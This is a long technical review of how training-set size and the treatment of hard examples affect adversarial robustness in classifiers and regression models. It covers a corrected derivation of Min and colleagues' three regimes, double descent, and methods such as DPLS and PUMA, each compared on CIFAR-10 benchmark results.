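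One training example is enough for ordinary classification. The learner multiplies the example by its label and uses the result as the weights of a linear classifier. Each weight is mostly noise, but over thousands of features the noise largely cancels while the signal adds up. The classifier therefore gets at most 1% of new inputs wrong. An attacker can shift every feature by ε against its weight, which lowers the score by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values, and noise does not cancel in that sum. A learner with *n* examples can average them, which shrinks the noise in each weight by a factor of √*n*.

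Unless ε is very small, a constant times $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$ examples brings the robust error down to 1%. With fewer than about $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d/\log d$, no learning method gets the robust error noticeably below 50%, which is the error from always giving the same answer. For example, if *d* = 10,000, every entry of θ is 1 or −1, σ = 6 and ε = 0.5, training on one example gives a standard error of about 0.3% and a robust error of almost 100%. The robust error falls to about 22% with 9 examples and below 1% with 16.

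The requirement also depends on the kind of data. In a second model, every feature is either 1 or −1, as in a black-and-white picture. Linear classifiers still need many more examples to resist attack. But a classifier that first rounds each feature to 1 or −1 undoes any attack that changes each feature by less than 1, so it needs no more data than an ordinary one. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues suggest that this is why robustness is comparatively easy on MNIST, whose pixels are nearly all black or white. On CIFAR-10, their network fitted the attacked training images almost perfectly but reached only 47% robust accuracy on the test set.

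### Three regimes for the loss on clean inputs

In that work, extra examples only help. Min, Chen and Karbasi (2020), in *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models*, study a similar Gaussian model and conclude that extra examples can make adversarially trained models generalize worse, meaning that their average loss on unaltered test inputs rises. None of their theorems concerns robust accuracy.

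They use a linear loss, $-y\langle w,x\rangle$, which is the classifier's score for the correct class with its sign reversed. This loss has no lower limit, so they restrict each weight to the range from −*W* to *W*. If every feature has the same average μ and the same noise σ, their main theorem distinguishes three regimes, with constants $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ between 0 and 1:

- Against a weak adversary (ε below $\delta_1\mu$), the clean loss falls with every added example.
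- Against a medium adversary (ε between $\delta_2\mu$ and μ), it falls, rises and falls again, a pattern known as double descent. The rising stage becomes arbitrarily long as ε approaches μ.
- Against a strong adversary (ε of μ or more), it rises from some sample size onwards.

The results for the weak regime are correct, as are those for the strong regime when ε is greater than μ. The medium regime comes from a mistake in the formula for the trained weights, and correcting it removes the rise.

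### The calculation for one feature

An ℓ∞ attack changes each feature separately, so a single feature is enough to check the theorem. Adversarial training chooses the weight *w* that maximises

$$\frac1n\sum_i\ \min_{|\delta_i|\le\varepsilon}\ y_i\,w\,(x_i+\delta_i)\;=\;wu-\varepsilon|w|,\qquad u=\frac1n\sum_i y_i x_i$$

For a positive weight, the right-hand side equals $w(u-\varepsilon)$. This is above zero only if *u* exceeds ε, and then the best weight is *W*. For a negative weight it equals $|w|(-u-\varepsilon)$, which is above zero only if *u* is below −ε, and then the best weight is −*W*. If *u* lies between −ε and ε, every weight except 0 gives a negative value. The solution is therefore

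$$\hat w=\begin{cases}W\,\mathrm{sign}(u) & \text{if } |u|>\varepsilon\\[2pt] 0 & \text{if } |u|<\varepsilon\end{cases}$$

Proposition 5 in Min and colleagues' preprint instead gives $W\,\mathrm{sign}(u-\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(u))$. The two formulas agree when |*u*| exceeds ε, but when |*u*| is smaller, the preprint's formula gives −*W*·sign(*u*). With *u* = 0.5, ε = 1.1 and *W* = 1, it gives a weight of −1, which makes $wu-\varepsilon|w|$ equal to −1.6. A weight of 1 makes it −0.6 and a weight of 0 makes it 0, so the preprint's formula gives the worst weight in the range.

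The formula comes from Lemma 10 of a companion paper by Chen, Min and colleagues (2020), *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*. Its proof assumes that *w* has the same sign as *u*, which turns the expression into $w(u-\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(u))$, but then maximises over the full range from −*W* to *W*, including the weights that the assumption excludes. The paper's August 2020 revision still contains the mistake, and Min and colleagues' 2021 conference paper still states all three regimes.

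The corrected clean loss follows from the distribution of *u*, which is normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ/√*n*:

$$L_n=-\mu W\,(p-q),\qquad p=\Phi\!\Big(\tfrac{(\mu-\varepsilon)\sqrt n}{\sigma}\Big),\qquad q=\Phi\!\Big(\!-\tfrac{(\mu+\varepsilon)\sqrt n}{\sigma}\Big)$$

Here *p* is the probability that training ends with the weight *W*, and *q* the probability that it ends with −*W*. If ε is below μ, *p* grows with *n* and *q* shrinks, so the clean loss falls with every added example and there is no double descent. At ε = μ, *p* stays at one half while *q* shrinks, and the loss still falls. If ε is above μ, both probabilities shrink to zero. The loss then falls until

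$$n=\frac{\sigma^2}{2\mu\varepsilon}\,\ln\frac{\varepsilon+\mu}{\varepsilon-\mu}$$

and rises towards zero afterwards. The table gives values for μ = 1, σ = 2 and *W* = 1. The last column is the average loss when an attacker also shifts the test inputs by ε.

| Examples | Clean loss, ε = 0.9, printed formula | Clean loss, ε = 0.9, corrected | Clean loss, ε = 1.1, printed formula | Clean loss, ε = 1.1, corrected | Robust loss, ε = 1.1, corrected |
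|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.315 | −0.349 | −0.283 | −0.333 | 0.356 |
| 4 | −0.340 | −0.511 | −0.202 | −0.442 | 0.084 |
| 16 | −0.204 | −0.579 | 0.113 | −0.421 | 0.042 |
| 64 | −0.311 | −0.655 | 0.311 | −0.345 | 0.034 |
| 256 | −0.576 | −0.788 | 0.576 | −0.212 | 0.021 |

At ε = 0.9, the printed formula produces the double descent, while the corrected formula produces a steady decrease. At ε = 1.1, the clean loss rises from about the sixth example on, but the robust loss falls throughout. The robust loss equals $(\varepsilon-\mu)Wp+(\varepsilon+\mu)Wq$, and adding examples lowers this sum for any ε.

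At ε = 1.1, the two losses diverge because the attack is stronger than the feature. A weight of 1 has an average robust loss of 0.1, while a weight of 0 has a loss of 0, so the most robust choice is to ignore the feature. With few examples, *u* often exceeds 1.1 by chance, and the learner keeps a weight that is useful on clean inputs. With many examples, *u* settles near 1 and the learner drops the feature, which makes it more robust but less accurate on clean inputs. If a score of 0 means a random guess, the expected standard accuracy is 58.5% with 4 examples and 54.1% with 256, and it approaches 50% as the number of examples grows, compared with 69.1% for a weight of 1.

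Min and colleagues instead suggest that the rise occurs because a larger training set gives the adversary more data to corrupt, and that this harm competes with the usual benefit of a larger sample. The corrected calculation doesn't need this competition to explain the rise, since the learner steadily improves on the adversarial training objective.

Double descent can still occur in this model if some features are weaker than the attack and others are stronger but very noisy, a case the theorem does not cover. For example, if ε is 1.1 and a second feature has an average of 1.2 and a noise of 20, the combined clean loss is −0.64 with 16 examples, −0.81 with 256, −0.73 with 1,024 and −0.89 with 16,384. The loss rises while the learner is giving up the weak feature and has not yet learned to rely on the noisy one.

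### The gap between robust and ordinary models

Chen and colleagues study how adding data changes the gap in clean loss between an adversarially trained model and an ordinary one. They find that the gap widens at first but eventually closes if ε is below μ, and widens with every added example if ε is above μ.

The mistake in the formula matters less here, because correcting the weights halves the published gap at every sample size, so the gap still rises and falls at the same points. For *d* identical features, *W* = 1 and a strong adversary, the gap approaches *d*μ instead of 2*d*μ, because the corrected robust model ends up ignoring every feature instead of giving each one a weight with the wrong sign.

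The gap can widen even while the robust model improves. At ε = 0.9 in the example above, the gap grows from 0.03 with one training example to 0.38 with 16. The robust model's clean loss improves from −0.349 to −0.579 over the same range, but the ordinary model improves faster. The gap then narrows to 0.21 with 256 examples, because the ordinary model can barely improve any further.

Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern when each feature takes only two values, although the gap then oscillates around its trend. They also note that predicting when the gap will start to narrow requires knowing the data distribution and the attack's strength.

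### A two-dimensional example with 0-1 loss

The linear loss is unusual because it rewards large scores without limit. Min and colleagues therefore constructed a second example, the Manhattan model, in which the loss is the number of misclassifications. Its proof does not use the faulty formula.

The inputs lie in *N* columns, each with one positive point at height μ and one negative point at height −μ. The classifier sets a boundary height for each column and labels everything above it positive. If several boundaries do equally well on the attacked training set, the learner picks the one closest to 0. The clean error is zero for every sample size if ε is below 2μ, but it grows with every added example if ε is between 2μ and 1/2.

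Suppose μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.3. In a column without training examples, the boundary stays at 0, which separates the two points correctly, but an attack can push either point across. If the training set contains the column's positive point, the learner lowers the boundary to −0.2, because an attacker can push that point down that far. The positive point is now safe, but the negative point, at −0.1, lies above the boundary, so the classifier gets it wrong even without an attack.

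Every newly sampled column therefore costs one correct answer on clean inputs and gains one under attack. With ten columns, the expected accuracies are:

| Training examples | Standard accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 1 | 95 | 5 |
| 10 | 67 | 33 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 |

The theorem describes only the middle column. The perfect score without any data comes from the tie-breaking rule, which happens to put the boundary in the right place. So the example proves that more data can reduce standard accuracy when the attack is strong, but it overstates how much accuracy a real learner could lose.

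### Simulations and evidence from images

Min and colleagues also ran three sets of simulations that do not depend on the linear loss, so they support the general pattern separately:

- With one Gaussian feature (μ = σ = 1) and 0-1 loss, clean error rose with sample size when ε was above 1. It fell after the third example when ε was 0.5 or less. For ε between 0.7 and 1, it rose and then fell.
- With a support vector machine, a linear classifier trained with a loss that penalises small margins, and two features with an average of 1, clean loss fell for small ε and rose for large ε. The change came between 0.5 and 0.7, so an attack weaker than the features was enough.
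- In linear regression with one input, the change came between 0.6 and 0.8 for normally distributed inputs and between 4 and 7 for whole-number inputs that averaged 6.

So an intermediate rise can occur under other losses, even though the theorem's argument for it fails for them. All three sets have only one or two features and measure loss only on clean inputs.

The strong regime probably doesn't describe ordinary image experiments. Min and colleagues write that they included it mainly for completeness, because attacks in practice are usually weaker than the signal. They do point to MNIST experiments where larger training sets lowered the standard accuracy of robust models at realistic budgets. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, however, training with more generated images raised both standard and robust accuracy. Standard accuracy should have fallen if the budget were larger than most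 of the useful features.

A shortage of data can also cause the trade-off between standard and robust accuracy. In *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization*, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) constructed a problem in which one predictor does well on both measures if data are unlimited. With a finite sample, adversarial training still lowered standard accuracy. Adding unlabelled data by the method Carmon and colleagues used on CIFAR-10 recovered most of the lost accuracy. This explanation fits the CIFAR-10 results better than the strong regime does.

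### When robust error itself rises

A larger training set can also raise the robust error if the model fits noisy labels exactly. The mechanism is easiest to see in ordinary linear regression. In *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression*, Nakkiran (2019) considers a model with *d* = 1,000 random features, true weights β of length 1 and label noise with standard deviation σ = 0.1. As in the perceptron model, the result depends on the number of examples relative to the number of weights.

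With fewer examples than weights, many sets of weights fit the training labels perfectly, and gradient descent from zero finds the shortest one. Its squared error on new inputs, leaving out the noise in the new labels, is approximately

$$\Big(1-\frac nd\Big)+\sigma^2\,\frac{n}{d-n}$$

The first term is the part of β that the examples do not yet determine, and it shrinks as *n* grows. The second comes from fitting the noise. As *n* approaches *d*, fewer solutions fit every label, until only one is left, and its weights have to be very large to reproduce the noise. The total falls until *n* = *d*(1 − σ) = 900, rises to a peak at 1,000 and then falls again, because beyond that point no solution can fit all the noise. Nakkiran cites earlier experiments in which neural networks also got worse with more data. *Provable More Data Hurt in High Dimensional Least Squares Estimator* (2020) strengthens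 the linear result by deriving the distribution of the error for finite samples.

Neither paper includes an attacker, but large weights also make a model easier to attack. An attack of Euclidean length ε can change a linear model's prediction by up to ε times the length of the weight vector. The table applies this to Nakkiran's example with ε = 0.5, using formulas that are accurate when *d* is large. In the penalised columns, the training loss is the total squared error plus 10 times the squared length of the weight vector. This penalty minimises the clean error in this example.

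| Examples | Clean error, exact fit | Clean error, with penalty | Error under attack, exact fit | Error under attack, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 1.04 | 1.03 |
| 900 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| 990 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 2.62 | 0.56 |
| 1,100 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| 2,000 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.34 | 0.34 |

Going from 900 to 990 examples more than triples the error under attack if the model fits the labels exactly. The penalty, which is the remedy in *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent* (2020), removes the rise in both kinds of error because a model that may miss the labels slightly doesn't need huge weights. A penalty that is far too small leaves most of the peak in place.

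An exact fit can harm robustness even without noise. *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise* (Donhauser et al., 2021) found that exact fits had higher robust error than regularised ones in linear regression and classification. In Nakkiran's example without noise, the clean error falls steadily as data are added. The error under attack, however, is 1.00 for weights of zero, 1.16 for an exact fit to 100 examples and 1.17 for an exact fit to 200. It drops below 1.00 only with more than 500 examples. With only a few hundred examples, the fit recovers too little of β to offset the error that an attacker can cause by exploiting non-zero weights. A strong enough penalty would keep the weights near zero until there were enough data.

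Hassani and Javanmard (2022), in *The curse of overparametrization in adversarial training*, analyse two-layer networks that are trained against attacks and whose first layer keeps its random starting weights. They derive an exact formula for the robust error when the numbers of examples, features and weights all grow in proportion, and find that having far more weights than examples can increase this error. The result concerns large networks rather than large datasets, because training a network of fixed size on more examples lowers the ratio of weights to examples.

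### Exact fitting and the number of nearby examples

The most general result on sample size comes from *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* (Peng and Yang, 2026), which considers every method that fits each training label to within a distance δ, whatever algorithm produces the fit. The function to learn is smooth, and the labels contain random noise. Without an attack, the best method that fits the labels exactly (δ = 0) approaches the true function at the same rate as the best method without that restriction. One such exact-fit method follows a smooth curve with a very narrow spike at each training point.

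An attacker can use those spikes. If the attack can move an input by a distance *r*, the attacker looks for the training point within *r* whose label has the most noise, and moves the input there. For methods that fit within δ, the lower bound on the squared error under attack therefore contains an extra term:

$$\int \mathbb{E}\,\max_{i:\ \|X_i-x\|\le r}\big(|\xi_i|-\delta\big)_+^2\,dx$$

where $\xi_i$ is the noise in the label of training point $X_i$, and the subscript + replaces negative values with zero. As the training set grows, more points lie within reach of each input, and the largest noise among them increases. Peng and Yang call this the curse of sample size.

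If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the largest noise among 10 nearby points is typically about 1.8, and among 1,000 points about 3.4. If the model fits every label exactly, the attacker can cause a squared error of about 3.4 with 10 points and 11.5 with 1,000. If the model may miss each label by up to 3, the error with 1,000 points drops to about 0.15, and the error with 10 points usually drops to zero. Peng and Yang prove that with a loose enough fit, the error under attack shrinks at the best possible rate again.

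The rise is slow, because the largest noise grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of points in reach, but adding more data of the same kind never stops it. Peng and Yang also cite work on linear models in which the clean error of an exact fit goes to zero while its error under attack grows without limit.

This resembles the explanation that hard images do harm because their labels are wrong. Early stopping makes the model fit the training data less closely, and deleting the noisiest examples removes the spikes, so either should help in this model. But the theorem covers regression with noise in every label, while most CIFAR-10 labels are correct.

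The theorem also gives no reason to expect a rise in the experiments with generated images. Training on the largest of those sets used most images only once or twice, too few times for the network to fit each label closely. The conditions for the curse are more likely in long training on a small set, where networks eventually fit even the hardest images.

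## Experiments that soften hard examples instead of deleting them

If hard examples do harm because training forces the network to fit them, reducing that pressure should help even if the images stay in the training set. Researchers have tried softer labels, smaller loss weights and weaker training attacks for these examples. On CIFAR-10, the best of these methods match or exceed deletion's robust accuracy and lose much less standard accuracy.

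### Softening labels in proportion to difficulty

A normal training label puts all its weight on the correct class, so the loss keeps falling until the network is completely confident. Label smoothing moves some of that weight to the other classes. Difficulty-proportional label smoothing (DPLS), a method from Lee and colleagues, moves more weight for harder images.

For the first 90 epochs, training runs as usual while the program adds up each image's 0-1 loss on the unperturbed version. It then rescales the totals to a score *s*, which is 0 for the easiest image and 1 for the hardest. With *C* classes, the new label is

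$$t_{\text{correct}}=1-(1-\lambda)\,s,\qquad t_{\text{each other class}}=\frac{(1-\lambda)\,s}{C-1}$$

where λ is the weight that the correct class keeps for the hardest image. On CIFAR-10, λ is 0.5. Suppose that the network never misclassified the easiest image, misclassified the hardest in all 90 epochs, and misclassified a blurred deer in 54. The deer's score is 54/90 = 0.6, so its new label gives "deer" 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7 and each of the other nine classes 0.3/9, or about 0.033.

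Cross-entropy is lowest when the prediction matches the label, so training on the softened label stops raising the perturbed photograph's probability of being a deer once it reaches 70%. Training on the original label would keep raising it towards 100%, which for a hard image usually means memorising the image.

The table compares treatments of CIFAR-10 at a perturbation size of 8/255, with robust accuracy measured under the A3 attack. Uniform smoothing gives the correct class a weight of 0.9 on every image, which is about the average weight under DPLS. Loss weighting keeps the original labels but uses the same difficulty score as DPLS to give harder images less weight in the loss. The TRADES penalty has no label to soften, so when training with TRADES, DPLS also reduces the penalty's weight on harder images.

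| Treatment | Standard accuracy, PGD training (%) | Robust accuracy, PGD training (%) | Standard accuracy, TRADES (%) | Robust accuracy, TRADES (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.19 | 51.80 | 85.66 | 54.08 |
| Hardest 10% deleted | 86.44 | 52.56 | 84.07 | 54.64 |
| Uniform smoothing | 86.96 | 51.99 | 86.32 | 54.02 |
| Loss weighting | 86.10 | 53.20 | 84.63 | 54.88 |
| DPLS | 87.13 | 54.03 | 85.36 | 55.19 |

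With PGD training, DPLS gained 2.23 points of robust accuracy and lost almost no standard accuracy. It also beat the best deletion result, from removing the hardest 20%, by 0.67 points in robust accuracy and 2.43 in standard accuracy. Uniform smoothing did almost nothing for robustness, so the gain depends on which images are softened. Loss weighting came second, perhaps because its loss is still lowest at full confidence, so the network approaches the same fit more slowly.

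DPLS raised robust accuracy in all twelve combinations of dataset, training method and budget that Lee and colleagues tested, and beat deletion in every one. Standard accuracy rose in five and never fell by more than 0.8 points. At a budget of 2/255, deletion lowered robust accuracy, while DPLS raised it by 1.47 points with PGD training and 0.50 points with TRADES.

Softening hard examples improved robustness on both easy and hard classes, whereas deletion may work partly by removing images of the hard classes. With DPLS and PGD training, robust accuracy rose from 67.62% to 68.66% on the five easier classes and from 35.98% to 39.44% on the five harder ones. The benefit also doesn't depend on changing the labels late in training, since a network trained from the first epoch on labels softened in advance reached 53.69% robust accuracy.

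Smoothing can weaken the gradients that some attacks follow, so the measured gain in robustness can depend on the attack. On SVHN with PGD training, DPLS raised robust accuracy from 52.88% to 76.53% under PGD, but only from 35.20% to 42.01% under A3. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy under the gradient-free RayS attack also rose, but by less, from 61.13% to 62.14%.

Lee and colleagues also extend their model in which hard examples have a memorisation feature, and offer a proof that the best label weight is proportional to the strength of an image's robust feature. The conclusion does not follow, because the quantity they minimise is linear in each image's label weight. Its minimum therefore lies at the ends of the allowed range, which for two classes runs from 0.5 to 1. A weight of 0.5 gives both classes equal probability, so the example contributes nothing to the trained weights. Under this model,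 it is therefore best to keep some examples with full labels and in effect delete the rest. The case for softening labels in proportion to difficulty is experimental. Softening may work better in practice because nobody knows exactly which images to keep and which to delete.

### Smaller weights and moving targets

In 2021, Liu and colleagues tried two ways of reducing the influence of hard examples, mostly in short training runs. The first, reweighting, multiplies each image's loss by the probability that the network gives the correct class under attack. An image with a probability of 0.9 therefore gets nine times the weight of one with 0.1. This is roughly the reverse of GAIRAT's weighting.

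The second replaces the label with an adaptive target. The program keeps a running average $\tilde t$ of the network's predictions on the perturbed image and trains on

$$t=\beta\,\mathbf 1_y+(1-\beta)\,\tilde t$$

where $\mathbf 1_y$ is the original label and β is 0.1. If the average prediction for a deer photograph is 0.2 for "deer" and 0.6 for "horse", the target is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28 for "deer" and 0.54 for "horse". The network then trains towards what it already believes, even if that is wrong. DPLS on CIFAR-10 always leaves the correct class with the largest share.

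They added each method to a fast form of adversarial training that stores every image's perturbation and improves it by one step per epoch. A 34-layer Wide ResNet trained this way on CIFAR-10 for 38 epochs had a published robust accuracy of 44.48% under AutoAttack. Reweighting raised this to 46.15%, and adaptive targets raised it to 51.17%. The result with adaptive targets was about the same as that of the strongest fast method in their comparison, which took more than four times as long. But they tested the final network without early stopping, so part of the gain may come from preventing a decline in robust accuracy late in training.

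Liu and colleagues also used extra data when they fine-tuned adversarially trained networks. They trained at a low learning rate and drew half of each batch from 500,000 extra photographs for CIFAR-10 or 531,131 for SVHN. They combined reweighting with the TRADES penalty. Before fine-tuning, robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 52.01% on CIFAR-10 and 67.77% on SVHN.

| Fine-tuning method | CIFAR-10, 1 epoch (%) | CIFAR-10, 5 epochs (%) | SVHN, 1 epoch (%) | SVHN, 5 epochs (%) |
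|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PGD training | 54.11 | 55.49 | 70.81 | 72.18 |
| Reweighting | 54.69 | 56.41 | 70.83 | 72.72 |
| Penalty | 54.73 | 56.55 | 72.29 | 73.17 |
| Both | 54.69 | 56.99 | 72.53 | 73.35 |

After five epochs on CIFAR-10, the combination was 1.50 points ahead of plain fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues argue that the penalty also makes hard images easier to fit, since the network's own answer on the clean image is an easier target than the true label. But the penalty applies to every image and raises robustness in ordinary TRADES training too, so reweighting alone is a more direct test of the idea. It added 0.92 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.54 on SVHN.

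Reweighting may only work on a network that is already reasonably good. When Lee and colleagues ran the 2021 code in full-length PGD training, robust accuracy under A3 fell from 51.81% to 21.93%, while adaptive targets raised it to 52.87%. The drop is likely because classes that the network learns first get higher probabilities and then higher weights, which leaves the other classes further behind. Loss weighting in the earlier table used a score accumulated over 90 epochs and did not cause such a drop.

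### Weaker training attacks near the boundary

PUMA, the method of Maroto and Frossard, leaves the label alone and changes the attack. It starts with a network that is already robust and uses DeepFool, an algorithm that searches for the nearest decision boundary, to estimate the margin $m_i$ of every training image. The margin is negative if the network misclassifies the image. Each image then gets its own perturbation budget:

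$$\varepsilon_i=\min\big(\varepsilon,\ \max(-\varepsilon,\,m_i)\big)$$

With ε = 8/255, the attack can change pixels by up to 8/255 in an image with a margin of 20/255, but by only up to 3/255 in an image with a margin of 3/255. If the margin is −5/255, the program reverses the attack and changes pixels by up to 5/255 to make the image easier to classify. PUMA also deletes the easiest images, those with the largest margins.

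They tested PUMA in the same setting as their deletion experiment, CIFAR-10 plus 1 million generated images. Standard accuracy rose from 87.87% to 91.37%, while robust accuracy barely changed, from 58.57% to 58.53%. Most of the improvement comes from the individual budgets. In a version with a weaker network for estimating margins, the budgets alone gave 89.91% standard accuracy, and also deleting the easiest 20% of images raised it to 90.65%.

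A smaller experiment compares deletion and softening on the same images. It first deletes the easiest 22% of the data, then tests four treatments of the 12% that a network had misclassified in every epoch.

| Treatment of the hardest 12% | Standard accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full budget of 8/255 | 88.87 ± 0.10 | 57.40 ± 0.17 |
| Deleted | 87.13 ± 0.10 | 58.39 ± 0.22 |
| Budget of 1/255 | 89.70 ± 0.08 | 57.87 ± 0.08 |
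| Budget set by margin | 90.66 ± 0.01 | 58.15 ± 0.01 |

Setting the budget by margin recovered about three quarters of the robustness that deletion gained and gave 3.53 points more standard accuracy. Extending the individual budgets to all the other images had no further effect.

Weaker training attacks normally raise standard accuracy but lower robustness, whereas PUMA raised both compared with using the full budget. But the robust accuracies again come from the Carlini and Wagner attack, so PUMA still needs to be tested with AutoAttack.

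PUMA is designed to avoid perturbations that carry an image across the true boundary between classes, but that may not be why it works, because margins from a better classifier gave worse results. With margins from a 70-layer Wide ResNet trained on 50 million generated images, standard accuracy was 88.83% and robust accuracy 54.80%. Margins from a ResNet-18 trained on the same data as the final network gave 91.37% and 58.53%. PUMA's benefit may instead depend on measuring how hard an image is for the network being trained, though the Wide ResNet's different training data could also explain the result.

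PUMA failed to preserve robustness on a harder dataset, a 100-class subset of ImageNet-21K with about 5.3 million images. TRADES reached 38.28% standard and 14.56% robust accuracy. Individual budgets raised standard accuracy to 43.69% but lowered robust accuracy to 13.05%. Deleting the easiest 10% of images as well resulted in 44.66% standard and 7.22% robust accuracy. More than 80% of the images were hard, with margins below 8/255, so most of the training used a weakened attack. Deleting the 10% with the largest margins also removed more than half of the images that kept the full budget.

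Ge and colleagues rank training images by difficulty, then train more strongly for robustness on easy images and less strongly on hard ones. In TRADES, they found that lowering the robustness penalty on the hardest 30% of images raised standard accuracy more, and reduced robustness less, than lowering it on the easiest 30%. They also applied the idea to GradAlign, a single-step form of adversarial training, by using larger attack steps for easier images. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 38.41% to 40.58%, and standard accuracy rose from 75.96% to 76.50%. Because the method changes the treatment of both easy and hard images, the result does not show how much of the improvement comes from the change to the hard ones.

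### Comparison with other remedies for robust overfitting

Several general remedies for robust overfitting also reduce the pressure to fit hard images. Self-adaptive training (Huang, Zhang and Zhang, 2020) replaces labels with a running average of the network's predictions on clean images and gives less weight to images whose averaged predictions are uncertain. Liu and colleagues found that the hardest tenth of CIFAR-10 received a weight of about 0.4, while the easiest tenth received nearly 1. They also examined instance-adaptive training, which raises an image's attack budget when the network withstands a larger attack and lowers it when the current attack succeeds. Easier images tended to end up with larger budgets (correlation 0.84).

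*Self-Adaptive Training* (2021), the extended version of the paper on the first method, reports that the method raised the robust accuracy of TRADES under AutoAttack by 1 to 3 points and greatly reduced the late decline. Lee and colleagues compared the method with temporal ensembling, distillation, and weight averaging in 200-epoch PGD training on CIFAR-10. Temporal ensembling also trains on averaged predictions, distillation trains on the outputs of other networks, and weight averaging tests a network whose weights are a running average of those from training.

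| Method added to PGD training | Standard accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy under A3 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.19 | 51.80 |
| Temporal ensembling | 85.83 | 52.84 |
| Self-adaptive training | 86.94 | 52.94 |
| Distillation and weight averaging | 88.28 | 53.49 |
| DPLS | 86.17 | 53.98 |
| DPLS and weight averaging | 87.14 | 55.91 |

DPLS is only 0.49 points more robust than distillation with weight averaging, and its standard accuracy is 2.11 points lower. Adding weight averaging to DPLS gained another 1.93 points, but the comparison has no row for weight averaging alone, so its contribution to the 55.91% is unknown. The first row exactly matches the result of the earlier 110-epoch experiment, so it may not come from a 200-epoch run.

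Treating hard images separately helps less when added to a stronger method. DPLS added 1.11 points to ordinary TRADES, but only 0.55 with adversarial weight perturbation (from 55.54% to 56.09%) and 0.55 with 1 million generated images (from 57.26% to 57.81%). These 0.55-point gains are close to the likely difference between two runs.

Lee and colleagues did not delete hard images in either setting, so the effect of deletion can only be estimated. Deleting the hardest 10% added 0.56 points to ordinary TRADES. If that gain halved as well, about 0.3 points would remain, too little to detect in a single run. Even this estimate may be too high, because deletion brought no gain in the experiment with 1 million generated images.

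With recent training methods, robust accuracy declines little late in training, so deleting hard examples has little decline left to prevent. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) lists data augmentation and methods that favour flat regions of the loss, including adversarial weight perturbation, among the established remedies for this decline. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) compares two newer methods, ReBAT and RPAT++, on CIFAR-10 with a variant of ResNet-18. Between the best and final checkpoints, robust accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 50.72% to 50.70% with ReBAT and from 51.00% to 50.71% with RPAT++. Yu and colleagues measured a fall of almost six points with plain PGD training and a similar network.

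Training can avoid the decline without identifying hard images. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) presents BETA-AT, which uses one objective to train the network and another to generate the attack. A ResNet-18 trained this way on CIFAR-10 showed no robust overfitting. The method could still indirectly reduce the pressure to fit hard images, as self-adaptive training does, but confirming this would require tracking the loss on hard and easy images separately.

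These 2025 comparisons do not include deletion. A direct test would delete the hardest 10% of training examples while training with ReBAT or adversarial weight perturbation, repeat each run several times, and measure the best checkpoints with AutoAttack.

### What the hard images still contribute

Softening only the hardest images is the fairest comparison with deleting them, because DPLS also changes the labels of moderately difficult images. Lee and colleagues tested this by giving the correct class a weight of 0.9 on the hardest images and leaving the other labels unchanged. Robust accuracy rose about as much as with deletion, but standard accuracy fell only slightly. The PUMA experiment on the hardest 12% had a similar result, with slightly lower robustness than deletion and much higher standard accuracy.

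In both experiments, the hard images helped the network on clean inputs but added little or nothing to its robustness at 8/255. This agrees with Xu and colleagues' finding that fitting atypical images helps with similar test images only when those test images are not attacked.

The labels of the hardest images also seem to matter more for standard accuracy than for robust accuracy. When Lee and colleagues lowered λ from 0.5 to 0.1, the hardest CIFAR-10 image got a label of 0.1 for each of the ten classes, which gives no information about the correct class. Robust accuracy barely changed, going from 54.03% to 53.92% with PGD training and from 55.19% to 55.38% with TRADES. Standard accuracy fell by 1.93 and 1.30 points, respectively, though some of that loss may come from moderately difficult images, whose labels also became softer.

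DPLS probably gets its additional robustness over deletion from those moderately difficult images. Deletion must either keep each one with its full label or remove it, while DPLS can keep it with a softened label. The advantage is also clear at a small attack budget of 2/255, where DPLS was more robust than deletion by 1.81 points with PGD training and 1.10 points with TRADES. This fits the earlier finding that a network can gain some robustness from even the hardest images when the attack is weak.
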